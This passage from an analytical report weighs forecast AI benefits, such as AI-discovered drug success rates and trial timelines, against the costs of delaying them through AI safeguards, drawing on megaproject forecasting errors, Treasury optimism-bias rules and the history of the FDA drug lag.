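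The phase 2 result covers only ten drugs, too few to show whether AI helped. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74% at the 95% confidence level. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a financial data company, considered the same 40% an improvement because it took 29% as the industry average. But if ordinary drugs pass phase 2 at Chancellor's rate of 28%, a group of ten would have four or more successes about 30% of the time by chance.

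The phase 1 result is less likely to be luck, but it may have other explanations. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements, and companies have reason to publicize success. Bender and colleagues, whose objection appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI programs work on established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are already less likely. By Chancellor's figures, the industry's phase 1 success rate fell from above 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23, largely because companies began looking for early signs of benefit in phase 1 and dropping drugs that showed none. A company can therefore raise its phase 1 rate by being less strict about which drugs it drops.

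IQVIA (2026) is the best check so far. It compared programs at small biotechnology companies whose use of AI IQVIA had verified with programs at companies of the same size that had not used AI. It is better evidence than the 2024 study because IQVIA verified which companies used AI and compared similar companies. IQVIA doesn't develop drugs, although it earns money from drug companies' trials. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programs passed phase 1, substantially more than in the comparison group. Their phase 2 success rate was about the same as that of other programs, and too few had finished phase 3 to analyze. The group of AI programs is still small, and IQVIA found no change in success rates across the industry as a whole.

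If AI were only getting weak drugs through phase 1, more of them should fail in phase 2, and that hasn't happened, so the gain in phase 1 looks real, though modest. A gain there also makes sense because phase 1 depends mostly on the molecule's properties, such as toxicity, while phase 2 depends mostly on whether the target was the right one. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* makes this distinction and concludes that AI is good at designing molecules with suitable properties but does not yet reduce the risk that the underlying biological hypothesis is wrong. PitchBook's explanation, that AI companies choose better targets, doesn't fit as well, because better targets should improve results mainly in phase 2.

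Goldman Sachs estimated from roughly 100 drug candidates that about 10% would succeed overall, compared with about 6% historically. The bank does business with both technology and drug companies, and its report presents drug discovery as part of the answer to investors who ask what the huge spending on AI achieves. More importantly, nobody has observed a 10% success rate. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reported in July that no AI-discovered drug had won FDA approval, so any estimate of the overall success rate has to combine results from early trials with assumptions about later ones.

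The table shows how such an estimate is calculated and how much it changes with its inputs. Each row multiplies a phase 1 success rate and a phase 2 success rate by Chancellor's ordinary rates for phase 3 and the regulator's review.

| Assumption | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28% | 6.7% |
| IQVIA's phase 1 rate, ordinary phase 2 | 75% | 28% | 10.6% |
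| Rates from Jayatunga and colleagues | 87.5% | 40% | 17.7% |
| The same, with phase 2 at the low end of its margin of error | 87.5% | 12% | 5.3% |

The second row comes close to Goldman's estimate without any improvement in phase 2, so 10% is a reasonable guess. The third row explains the more ambitious claim that AI could double the productivity of drug research. *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development* repeats that claim and acknowledges that it uses historical success rates for phase 3. The last row shows that the same small study is compatible with drugs found with AI doing slightly worse than others.

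Even a 10% success rate would be valuable. The IQVIA Institute expects companies to launch 70 to 80 new medicines a year worldwide over the next five years. If every drug in development gained as much as the second row assumes, there would eventually be about 40 more each year. But the industry's success rate was already roughly 10% in the 2014 analysis, so AI would be returning it to an earlier level, which is far less than curing most diseases. Confirming the improvement would also take a long time. Even if exactly ten of 100 AI-discovered drugs entering phase 1 won approval, 100 ordinary drugs with a 6% success rate would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

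### The drugs that have gone furthest

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is the most successful drug on any list of drugs found with AI. Takeda, a Japanese drug company, bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion upfront. Two phase 3 trials randomly assigned patients to zasocitinib, a placebo or Amgen's pill Otezla, and neither patients nor doctors knew who got which. The trials enrolled 1,801 patients in total, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. After 16 weeks, about 30% of the patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* covers a separate trial against Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that acts on the same protein, TYK2. In that trial, more than 35% of the patients on zasocitinib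 had clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu.

These are strong results from large trials, although they come from Takeda's own announcements. They show that a better molecule for a known target can make a real difference to patients. It is less clear how much credit AI deserves. Nimbus designed the drug with Schrödinger, a software company whose main tool simulates the physics of how a molecule binds to its target, and machine learning played a supporting role. Zasocitinib would not count as a drug found with AI under a definition that requires AI to have chosen the target.

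Rentosertib is a better test of the larger claim because the software chose its target, an enzyme called TNIK, by analyzing molecular data from patients. The drug is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that often kills within about five years of diagnosis. Its phase 2a trial, a small, early kind of phase 2, enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. In the results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less.

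The result is encouraging, but the trial mainly tested safety, and the margins of error for those two groups overlap. The same article warned that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as others. A larger, longer trial is needed to show whether rentosertib slows the disease and helps patients live longer.

Other drugs did worse:

- BenevolentAI, a British company, used its software to choose the target for an eczema ointment. In a placebo-controlled phase 2a trial in 2023 the ointment was safe but did no better than placebo against itching and inflammation.
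- Recursion, an American company that uses software to compare images of treated cells, tested an existing compound, REC-994, against a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. The 62 patients in its phase 2 trial tolerated the drug, and brain scans after a year hinted at a benefit, but longer follow-up did not confirm it. Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. PharmaVoice reports that this and a setback with another drug led the company to cut its pipeline.
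- Exscientia, which Recursion later bought, designed a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder with the Japanese company Sumitomo. They dropped it after phase 1, even though it appeared safe, as *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes. Exscientia also stopped a program against a protein called A2A after a competitor's data suggested that such drugs would not work well.

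Most drugs fail, so these failures don't prove that AI is useless. They do fit the pattern in the pooled data, because several of the drugs were safe but didn't help enough patients. The statistics also depend on how analysts classify each drug. One analyst could count Exscientia's drug as a phase 1 success because it was safe, and another could count it as a failure because it went no further.

A few other drugs are close behind zasocitinib. MedCity News reports that Generate Biomedicines was entering phase 3 with an AI-designed antibody for severe asthma. IntuitionLabs cites a 2026 count of 117 drugs that companies had developed with some help from AI, eight of which had advanced beyond phase 2. None had reached the market by the time of the Axios report, and zasocitinib was the closest to approval. Takeda announced in September that the FDA had accepted its application for zasocitinib,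 with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027.

AI laboratories have made less progress with drugs than the specialized companies. Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis also runs, builds on AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis said in January 2025 that he expected its first drugs to be in trials by the end of that year. According to MedCity News, the company has since pushed the start back to the end of 2026. The Townhall column cites OpenAI's work on antibiotics, but that work is at a stage where the specialized companies also had good results, and most of their drugs failed later. All the drugs with trial results above came from specialized software rather than a general-purpose model like ChatGPT or Claude.

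No AI-discovered drug has yet been shown to save lives outside a trial. Zasocitinib may soon relieve a good deal of suffering from psoriasis, but the disease rarely kills, so approving the drug would barely change an estimate of lives saved. The breast screening tool that Newton cites has a better record, but that record doesn't support a forecast about new cures.

### Whether the record applies to stronger AI

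Supporters of faster development can answer that this record reflects old technology. Rentosertib entered its first trial in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the other drugs that have finished phase 2 are about as old. Drugs take ten years to get through trials, so their results always reflect the AI of a decade earlier. The failure of a 2023 ointment is therefore weak evidence about the far more capable system in Amodei's forecast.

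The age of these drugs is a good reply to anyone who cites their record as proof that AI will never cure diseases, but it isn't evidence that AI will. Supporters who dismiss the drugs as too old to count against the forecast also can't cite their higher phase 1 success rate in its favor.

Skeptics' stronger argument is that more intelligence doesn't make patients respond faster. Trials are long partly because researchers have to wait to see a drug's effects. Takeda measured the main results after 16 weeks and kept following patients for a year, and trials in slower diseases take much longer. Trials also need enough people to detect rare side effects. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about one person in a thousand. Ruling out a rarer side effect takes more people, however well the drug is designed. Takeda's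 application rests on nearly 3,000 patients, about as many as this calculation requires.

Stronger AI could still shorten trials. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. This supports Amodei's argument that very effective drugs get through trials quickly. AI could also help hospitals find suitable patients and companies plan the next trial before the last one ends. O'Dwyer thinks the gaps between trials are among the largest remaining causes of delay, though his company sells services that would close them. But Axios cites survey data suggesting that the number of new drug programs could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. If those programs compete for the same hospitals and patients, recruitment could become even slower.

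The largest possible gain would come from fewer drugs failing. If AI predicted perfectly which drugs would work, every drug entering phase 1 would reach patients, instead of one in fifteen, even if trials took as long as they do now. A writer in the biotechnology newsletter Timmerman Report argues that better odds in phase 2 would help more than an equal improvement at any other stage, yet most AI work concentrates on earlier steps, where researchers have plenty of data. A much stronger AI might change that, since it could reason about human biology instead of only fitting molecules to targets. But according to Axios, some skeptics fear that designers still don't account enough for differences between people, and that about 90% of new drugs will keep failing.

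A ten-year path also limits how soon cures could come. A drug that entered phase 1 in January 2027 and moved at the average speed would reach patients in 2037, a year after the end of the period in which Amodei expects most major diseases to become curable. His forecast therefore requires drugs that are much better than today's or regulators who accept much less evidence. It will also take years to learn whether the newest models can produce such drugs. Scientists who started a project with the models of late 2026 and moved as fast as Insilico did with rentosertib would publish their first phase 2 results in about 2032.

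## How often large projects deliver the benefits forecast for them

Public works provide some evidence for judging a forecast of cures before the trials are over. Planners have to state the benefits they expect before a government pays for a railway or a bridge, and researchers can later compare those forecasts with the results, such as the number of passengers. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish professor of planning, has made this comparison for hundreds of projects. Passenger numbers are a different kind of benefit from cures, but few other benefits have both a written forecast and a reliable count.

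### Railways and roads

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects*, studied 27 railways and 183 roads, bridges and tunnels in 14 countries, all completed between 1969 and 1998. They compared the forecast that decision makers had when they approved each project with traffic in the first year of operation. A railway forecast to carry 100,000 passengers a day that carried 60,000 would have a shortfall of 40%.

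The average railway carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast, and nine in ten forecasts were too high. The sample was small, and this average leaves out two German lines that the researchers treated as statistical outliers because they did far better than expected. With those lines included, the shortfall is 40%, which is less well known but still large.

Road forecasts were also unreliable, and half of them missed by more than 20%. But on average they were too low, with traffic 9.5% higher than forecast. A government that cut its road forecasts by as much as the railway results suggest would build roads that were too small. Neither kind of forecast became more accurate over the 30 years.

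Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, used a larger database of 2,062 projects of eight types, including energy projects, in 104 countries. On average, costs were 39% above the estimate and benefits were 10% below it. For the 327 projects with data on both, costs averaged 53% above the estimate and benefits 11% below. An overrun and shortfall of that size would turn a forecast return of $1.50 on each dollar into about 87 cents.

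The consultancy Oxford Global Projects later collected data on 7,043 projects, three quarters of them in information technology (IT), for Britain's Department for Transport. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021) reports that average delays ranged from 4% for train purchases to 32% for buildings. Railways delivered 25% less benefit than forecast, while IT projects delivered 21% more. British IT projects, however, delivered 29% less benefit than forecast and had delays of 78%.

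### Why the forecasts are too high

Planners may be too hopeful, picturing the steps of their own project and overlooking what could go wrong. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy when it concerns time. Optimism bias is the broader tendency of forecasts to overstate benefits and understate cost and time.

Planners may also mislead on purpose, because a favorable forecast helps a project win approval. Flyvbjerg calls this strategic misrepresentation. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, on a bus terminal that had gone some $300 million over budget: "If people knew the real cost from the start, nothing would ever be approved." Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected the reasons that project managers and researchers gave for wrong traffic forecasts on 234 projects. Deliberately slanted forecasts were the second most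 common reason given for railways but not a main one for roads, where the usual explanation was uncertainty about how many trips people would make and how land would be used.

Stated reasons are weak evidence, as the researchers admit. The contrast between rail and road is stronger evidence. Natural optimism doesn't explain why only rail forecasts are consistently too high, since road planners are presumably just as optimistic. Rail projects typically compete harder for money, which gives their promoters more reason to exaggerate. It can still be hard to tell whether a promoter is lying, because people who want a project to go ahead tend to believe the figures that support it.

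Competition also causes shortfalls, even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose ten cities each propose a railway that would really carry 100,000 passengers a day, and each forecast contains a random error with a standard deviation of 30,000. The highest forecast will be about 146,000 on average. If the government funds that line, it will carry about 32% fewer passengers than forecast, although the ten forecasts were right on average. Anyone who argues against an AI slowdown by citing the most impressive of many hoped-for cures is making the same kind of selection.

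### Reference class forecasting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked with a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

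The expert's second answer was a rough version of reference class forecasting, which corrects a forecast by the actual results of similar past projects. It has three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new one.
2. Find out how the results in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Suppose a city expects 100,000 daily passengers on its first metro line and needs 60,000 to make the line worthwhile. The 27 railways above carried 39.5% fewer passengers than forecast on average. If the city adjusts its forecast by that average, it gets 60,500, which is just enough. But 20 of the 27 carried less than 60% of their forecast, so the line has only about one chance in four of reaching 60,000. The average is above 60% mainly because the two German lines did so well.

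The city's planners might reply that their line is better than the others, and they may be right. But the *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that adjusting a forecast for such differences can bring the optimism back unless the adjustment rests on objective evidence.

The method also assumes that planners want an accurate forecast. When they don't, Flyvbjerg and colleagues recommend changes to the rules, such as independent review and publication of every forecast. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein would also reward accurate forecasters and penalize inaccurate ones.

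### The British Treasury's adjustments

The British government requires its departments to correct for optimism when they appraise public spending. The current edition of HM Treasury's manual, *The Green Book* (2026), tells officials to raise their estimates of cost and time, lower their estimates of benefits, and base the size of each correction on the past forecasting errors of their own or similar organizations.

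Officials without such records can use the standard percentages in HM Treasury's supplementary guidance, *Optimism Bias*. They start from the upper values, which the table shows for three types of project.

| Type of project | Added to capital cost | Added to construction time | Taken off benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 4% | No figure |
| Unusual civil engineering | 66% | 25% | No figure |
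| Equipment, software and leading-edge development | 200% | 54% | No figure |

The last column is empty because the consultants who produced the percentages in 2002 lacked the data to recommend any for benefits. Under the guidance, officials should instead calculate how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile, and consider how likely that is. The rule therefore covers benefits as well as costs, but only costs and time have standard figures. In *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), the Treasury raises the cost of a £100 million project to £166 million and leaves its benefits unchanged.

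The Treasury lets officials reduce the correction as they identify and prevent particular risks. Cahal Moran, a behavioral economist at the London School of Economics, wants to end this practice because optimism also affects how people judge their handling of risks. De Reyck and colleagues write that the 200% figure may never have been accurate, since Oxford Global Projects found an average overrun of 69% for IT projects at the same early stage.

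Officials also use the Green Book to appraise regulations. When they appraise an AI safeguard, they should lower the forecast benefits that it would delay, even though these count as a cost of the regulation and the rule is to raise costs. The rule exists because forecasts of benefits tend to be too high, and these forecasts of what AI will achieve come largely from people with an interest in it.

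### Disputes over the data

De Reyck and colleagues judged the 2021 analysis rigorous on the whole, but they couldn't repeat it because the data are confidential. They noted that most projects seemed to be large and that only 6% were British. They recommended testing how well the results predicted the outcomes of projects outside the sample.

The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate researchers compare with the final result. At the last stage before approval, the Department for Transport advised adding 3% to the estimated cost of a road, while Oxford Global Projects found an average overrun of 22%. De Reyck and colleagues think the gap may arise because the department often starts from an estimate that already allows for known risks. If so, both figures could be right, but adding 22% to the department's estimate would count the same risks twice.

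The benefit shortfall for rail also varies between sources, from 51% or 40% in the 2005 study to 34% in the 2015 database and 25% in the 2021 one. These figures differ too much to treat any of them as a constant for railways, let alone for other projects.

Another objection is that first-year traffic may be too early a measure, since people take time to change their habits. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein reply that projects with fewer users than forecast in the first year also tend to have fewer than forecast later. The shortfalls therefore usually last, though they may shrink. Traffic studies are also biased in the other direction, which gets less attention, because they include only projects that opened and so miss failures like the 40% of curriculum teams that gave up.

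### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating difficulties could be useful. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), based on 11 projects, he argued that planners would never start many good projects if they knew how hard the work would be, but that once committed, they discover solutions and benefits they hadn't foreseen. He called this mechanism the hiding hand and believed it was typical of large projects.

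If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their forecast by more than costs do. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested this with the 327 projects for which they knew both costs and benefits, and found that it happened in only 22% of them. One was Denmark's Great Belt bridge, where costs were 45% above forecast and benefits were 90% above forecast. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein say Hirschman generalized from a few cases like this.

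Several scholars disputed the conclusion. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) replied that he agrees the hiding hand exists and denies only that it is typical. His evidence is good for the benefits he measured, which are mostly traffic and electricity, but weaker for benefits that nobody forecast. If a railway attracts a new industry to a town, the database records only the extra passengers. Hirschman's idea was partly about such surprises, so the test is probably too strict, though 22% is so low that surprises would have to be both common and large for his claim to hold.

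### How far the lesson applies to AI

People who forecast AI's benefits have incentives similar to those of people who promote large projects. They often want permission to build, money from investors or lighter rules, and they lose little if the benefits arrive late or not at all. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein note that estimates for American regulations have a better record. The small studies available found errors in both directions but no systematic bias. They credit this partly to officials who are competent, protected from politics and accountable to the public. AI executives are competent, but nobody protects them from commercial pressure, so it is reasonable to expect their forecasts of benefits to be too high.

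It is hard to say how much to correct forecasts of AI's benefits, because nobody has agreed on a reference class for AI. Suppose a company forecasts a benefit of 100. Correcting it by the 2005 railway sample gives 49, or 60 if the German lines are included. Correcting it by British IT projects gives 71, and by IT projects worldwide gives 121. Although AI is software, the worldwide IT figure may not suit it, because most IT projects install systems that others have already shown to work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that reference classes are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. The method can also miss outcomes beyond anything in the past, as they acknowledge, and curing most diseases within a decade would be one.

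The method works better on smaller claims. A single new drug, for example, has a well-documented reference class in the success rates Chancellor compiled. Histories of whole technologies are another possible source, but they are fewer and harder to compare.

People who doubt AI can also make mistakes with past data. After the oil crises of the 1970s, Danish road planners assumed that the fall in traffic would last, and their forecasts were far too low when traffic grew again in the 1980s. Someone who assumes that medicine will keep advancing at its recent pace could make the same error. Safeguards may also cost less than expected, because regulated companies sometimes find cheaper ways to comply.

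Even a large correction to the forecast benefits has a limited effect on the argument about delay. If AI saved 51% fewer people than Barnett assumed, his ten-year pause would have to reduce extinction risk by about four percentage points instead of eight to be worthwhile. That difference matters to someone who puts the risk at 5%, but not to someone who puts it at 2% or 20%. The chance that the cures never arrive could matter more than a shortfall in their benefits, but studies of railways that opened can't be used to estimate that chance.

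## Earlier technologies: promises that failed and delays that cost lives

Earlier technologies provide some evidence about promises that never came true, but it is patchy because few people who promised transformative benefits wrote down a number and a date.

### Promises that came late or not at all

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected those children to live far longer than his own generation, as scientists learned what causes aging. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock recounts that a few days later Strauss told reporters that such electricity might be close at hand and that he hoped to live to see it. It had not arrived when he died in 1974, and American households still pay for electricity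 by the kilowatt-hour.

Some of Strauss's defenders argue that he was thinking of nuclear fusion, which the commission was researching in secret. Wellock found no sign of this in Strauss's papers, and in 1955 Strauss described fusion as very distant. People in the electricity industry doubted the forecast from the start. The president of an Ohio utility called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even with free fuel, customers would have had to pay for the power stations and the lines.

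In 1969 a group of lobbyists and doctors took out newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer, and suggested doing it by the United States' 200th birthday in 1976. Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which began the "war on cancer", in December 1971. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and because doctors find cancers earlier and treat them better.

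Forecasts from the Human Genome Project, which determined the full sequence of human DNA, were more careful. *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), by the project's American leader, described an imaginary medical visit in 2010 in which a young smoker learns about his risks from genetic tests. *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins and McKusick, 2001) forecast that genetic prediction of disease and drug response would reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so".

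In 2010, Collins called the consequences for clinical medicine so far "modest", according to Scientific American's *Where's my genome sequence*. He said in HealthDay's *Human Genome Turns 10* (2010) that most of the revolution lay 10 to 20 years ahead, so the benefit was at least as far away as it had been in 2001. Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, concluded that the predictions of 1999 had failed. That is a little harsh, since doctors now use genetic tests to choose several cancer drugs, and sequencing became faster than many people had expected. But genetic prediction of common diseases is still not a routine part of most people's care.

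Gene therapy treats a disease by giving the patient's cells a working gene. Doctors first tried it on a child with an inherited immune disorder in 1990, and by 1995 a panel advising the National Institutes of Health was warning that researchers had oversold it and that no trial had clearly shown a benefit. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with an engineered virus. The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, and the whole field slowed. The agency first approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease in December 2017.

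It is hard to say how much of those 18 years was due to caution, because the viruses that researchers used in the 1990s were often dangerous or ineffective, and finding better ones took time. James Wilson's institute had run the Gelsinger trial, and his laboratory later discovered the virus that now carries a missing gene into babies with a muscle-wasting disease. The disease used to kill most of them before the age of two.

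IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, is the most similar of these cases to present AI. IBM began applying Watson to medicine after the system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM's chief executive called health care the company's moonshot, without giving a date. Doctors in Bangalore found that the program's advice agreed with their own for 93% of breast cancer patients, but nobody showed that it helped patients live longer. In 2018 the health news site STAT reported that, according to IBM's own documents, the program had made unsafe and incorrect recommendations after being trained on a small number of invented cases. IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

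Cancer treatment, genetic medicine and gene therapy all improved, though years or decades later than people had hoped. Free electricity never came, and neither did any proven benefit from Watson. A safeguard that delays a technology can lead to deaths if the technology eventually works, even decades late, but does patients no harm if it never works. When the promises were new, nobody could reliably tell which technologies would work.

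### What a list of failures leaves out

A list of failed promises can't show how often promises fail, because its compiler chose only the failures. "Too cheap to meter" is famous because it was wrong. Other forecasts were too cautious. In early 2020 Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known expert on infectious disease, said a Covid-19 vaccine would take 12 to 18 months. Many experts thought this too hopeful, since the fastest vaccine until then, against mumps, had taken about four years. But vaccinations outside trials began in Western countries in December 2020. The two mRNA vaccines gave about 95% protection against illness in their main trials, while the FDA had asked for at least 50%. The International Energy Agency similarly underestimated the growth of solar power for years, while the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in a decade.

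Some of the largest benefits had no famous forecast. Alexander Fleming promised nothing like modern antibiotics when he noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, reports that American deaths from tuberculosis fell from 23.4 per 100,000 people in 1950 to 1.4 in 1977. He credits drugs with only about half of this fall, because the death rate had already been dropping by more than 4% a year since early in the century. Crediting them with the whole fall would therefore about double their estimated benefit.

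To estimate p without this bias, a researcher would need a list of every large promise made in some past year, compiled before anyone knew the results. Flyvbjerg could come close for railways because governments keep the forecasts. No comparable list seems to exist for whole technologies, so these cases show that impressive promises often fail or come late, but they don't establish the rate.

### The American drug lag

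In 1962 Congress, which already required proof that a new drug was safe, began to require proof that it worked. It acted after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies, mostly outside the United States. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, and Wardell and Lasagna, in *Regulation and Drug Development*, point out that the new requirements would not have prevented such a disaster. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, calls the 1962 law the second and more damaging thalidomide tragedy, on the grounds that fewer good drugs reached patients.

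The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks how many people died waiting for the FDA to approve a drug that will now start saving lives. Critics of AI safeguards reason in the same way, but without the data that the FDA's critics had.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, made the first influential estimate of the loss. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict how many drugs with new active ingredients companies would introduce each year, given the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He predicted about 41 a year after 1962 if the law had not passed, but companies introduced about 16.

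Peltzman then used prices and sales to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to buyers, measured by how much more than the price they would have been willing to pay. The law's supporters believed that many of these drugs would have been useless. If doctors had been buying useless drugs, their purchases should have dropped as they learned from experience, but sales of the pre-1962 drugs held up well over four years. Hospitals, whose expert committees were slower to adopt these drugs, had doubled the drugs' share of their purchases by the fourth year. Peltzman put the loss from missing drugs at $300–400 million a year, and the waste avoided at $100–150 million at most. Including higher prices for the remaining drugs, the law cost patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

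Economists soon disputed the method, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a comment in the same journal. Gieringer, himself a critic of the FDA, thought the most important problem was that Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline in new drugs. The number of new drugs had begun to fall some months before the law took effect, other countries saw a similar decline, and companies may have become more careful on their own after thalidomide. Peltzman partly answered these objections with a comparison to Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide decline can't explain that change, although greater caution among American companies might.

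Peltzman's estimate also measured money instead of health, and people have paid a lot for worthless medicines. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) gave more direct evidence about patients by comparing which drugs were available in the two countries. Between 1962 and 1971, nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Because Britain had good doctors and comparable medical standards, the comparison showed what American patients were missing.

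Some of Wardell's estimates for particular drugs are harder to trust. Henninger's *Drug Lag* cites his estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from more dangerous sleeping pills during the five years before the FDA cleared nitrazepam in 1971. But Wardell's 1979 article *Rx* still lists nitrazepam as missing from the American market, so the delay in Henninger's account can't be right.

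### What a delayed heart drug cost

The best-documented loss concerns beta blockers, drugs that reduce the strain on the heart. In 1979 the FDA argued that caution had spared Americans the side effects of practolol, a British beta blocker. Wardell replied that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors gave it to the right heart attack patients, and that its harm would be small by comparison. But Gieringer counts about 1,000 injured patients, and *Testing times*, a study of British drug regulation, describes practolol as the country's worst drug disaster of the 1970s.

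In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, another beta blocker, to prevent second heart attacks. The agency estimated that the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so Wardell had been roughly right about the benefit. A trial had shown timolol's effect seven months earlier. Gieringer multiplied the yearly benefit by those seven months and got about 4,000 to 5,800 preventable deaths. He also gave a figure of 45,000 to 70,000 by counting from 1974, when the first clinical evidence for such drugs appeared.

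The smaller figure is more convincing because by then a trial had established the benefit, but it depends on doctors prescribing timolol to every suitable patient at once. Doctors could also have prescribed propranolol, a beta blocker the FDA had approved for other uses in 1968, though most were reluctant to use it without approval for this purpose.

Early evidence could also mislead. In 1969 an FDA official blocked a company's trial of aspirin for people who had had a heart attack. The government began a similar trial in 1974, and Wardell wrote that if it confirmed the expected benefit, the delay would have been extremely harmful. That trial, published in 1980, found no reduction in deaths. Later, larger studies showed that aspirin does prevent deaths after a heart attack, so people probably did die because of the delay, although the 1980 result suggested otherwise.

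### Adding up the lives

Gieringer also tried to estimate how many lives would be lost if all new drugs were delayed. With the help of doctors and pharmacologists, he judged how much of the fall in deaths from high blood pressure, stroke, infections and other diseases between 1950 and 1977 came from new drugs, and arrived at 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people. In a population of roughly 200 million, this means that the drugs of an average decade in that 27-year period eventually saved 37,000 to 76,000 lives a year, so delaying them all by one year would lose that many lives. For the FDA's review times of 8 to 19 months, he estimated a loss of 21,000 to 120,000 lives a decade, with tuberculosis left out of the low figure.

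This is V × d in the formula for forgone benefits. Gieringer admits that it may be too high, because some benefits don't depend on the date of approval. For example, doctors made little use of drugs for high blood pressure until a public campaign more than a decade after the first ones appeared. He also counts the whole review as delay, which assumes that the alternative is no compulsory review, the policy he favored. The loss would be smaller if the alternative were a faster regulator.

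Gieringer also counted three drug disasters that Americans escaped in the 1960s, involving a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 people abroad, a diarrhea remedy that injured thousands in Japan, and thalidomide. Each might have killed or disabled as many as 10,000 Americans, or about 30,000 in all, which is more than his lowest estimate of the lives lost to delay. He gave the FDA little credit for sparing Americans these disasters, because trials probably would not have revealed the inhaler's danger, and 13 of 22 animal experiments failed to reveal thalidomide's effects.

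Faster review carries risks too. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, found that drugs approved just before a legal deadline were more likely to have problems later, including withdrawal for safety reasons, according to the Harvard Gazette's *FDA deadlines may compromise drug safety by rushing approvals* (2008). Wardell and Lasagna, who did much to establish that the drug lag existed, wrote that the losses did not show the law itself was at fault, and blamed the way officials interpreted it.

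### Vaccines, rice and reactors

The deaths that Covid-19 vaccines prevented show how large V can be. A team at Imperial College London fitted a model of the epidemic to recorded deaths in 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. In 2022 they estimated that vaccination had prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, or 19.8 million if the model used excess deaths instead of officially reported ones. In 2025, John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated only about 2.5 million for 2020 to 2024. The estimates differ more than fivefold, even for a product that billions of people received, and much of the gap comes from how deadly each team assumed the virus would have been for unvaccinated people.

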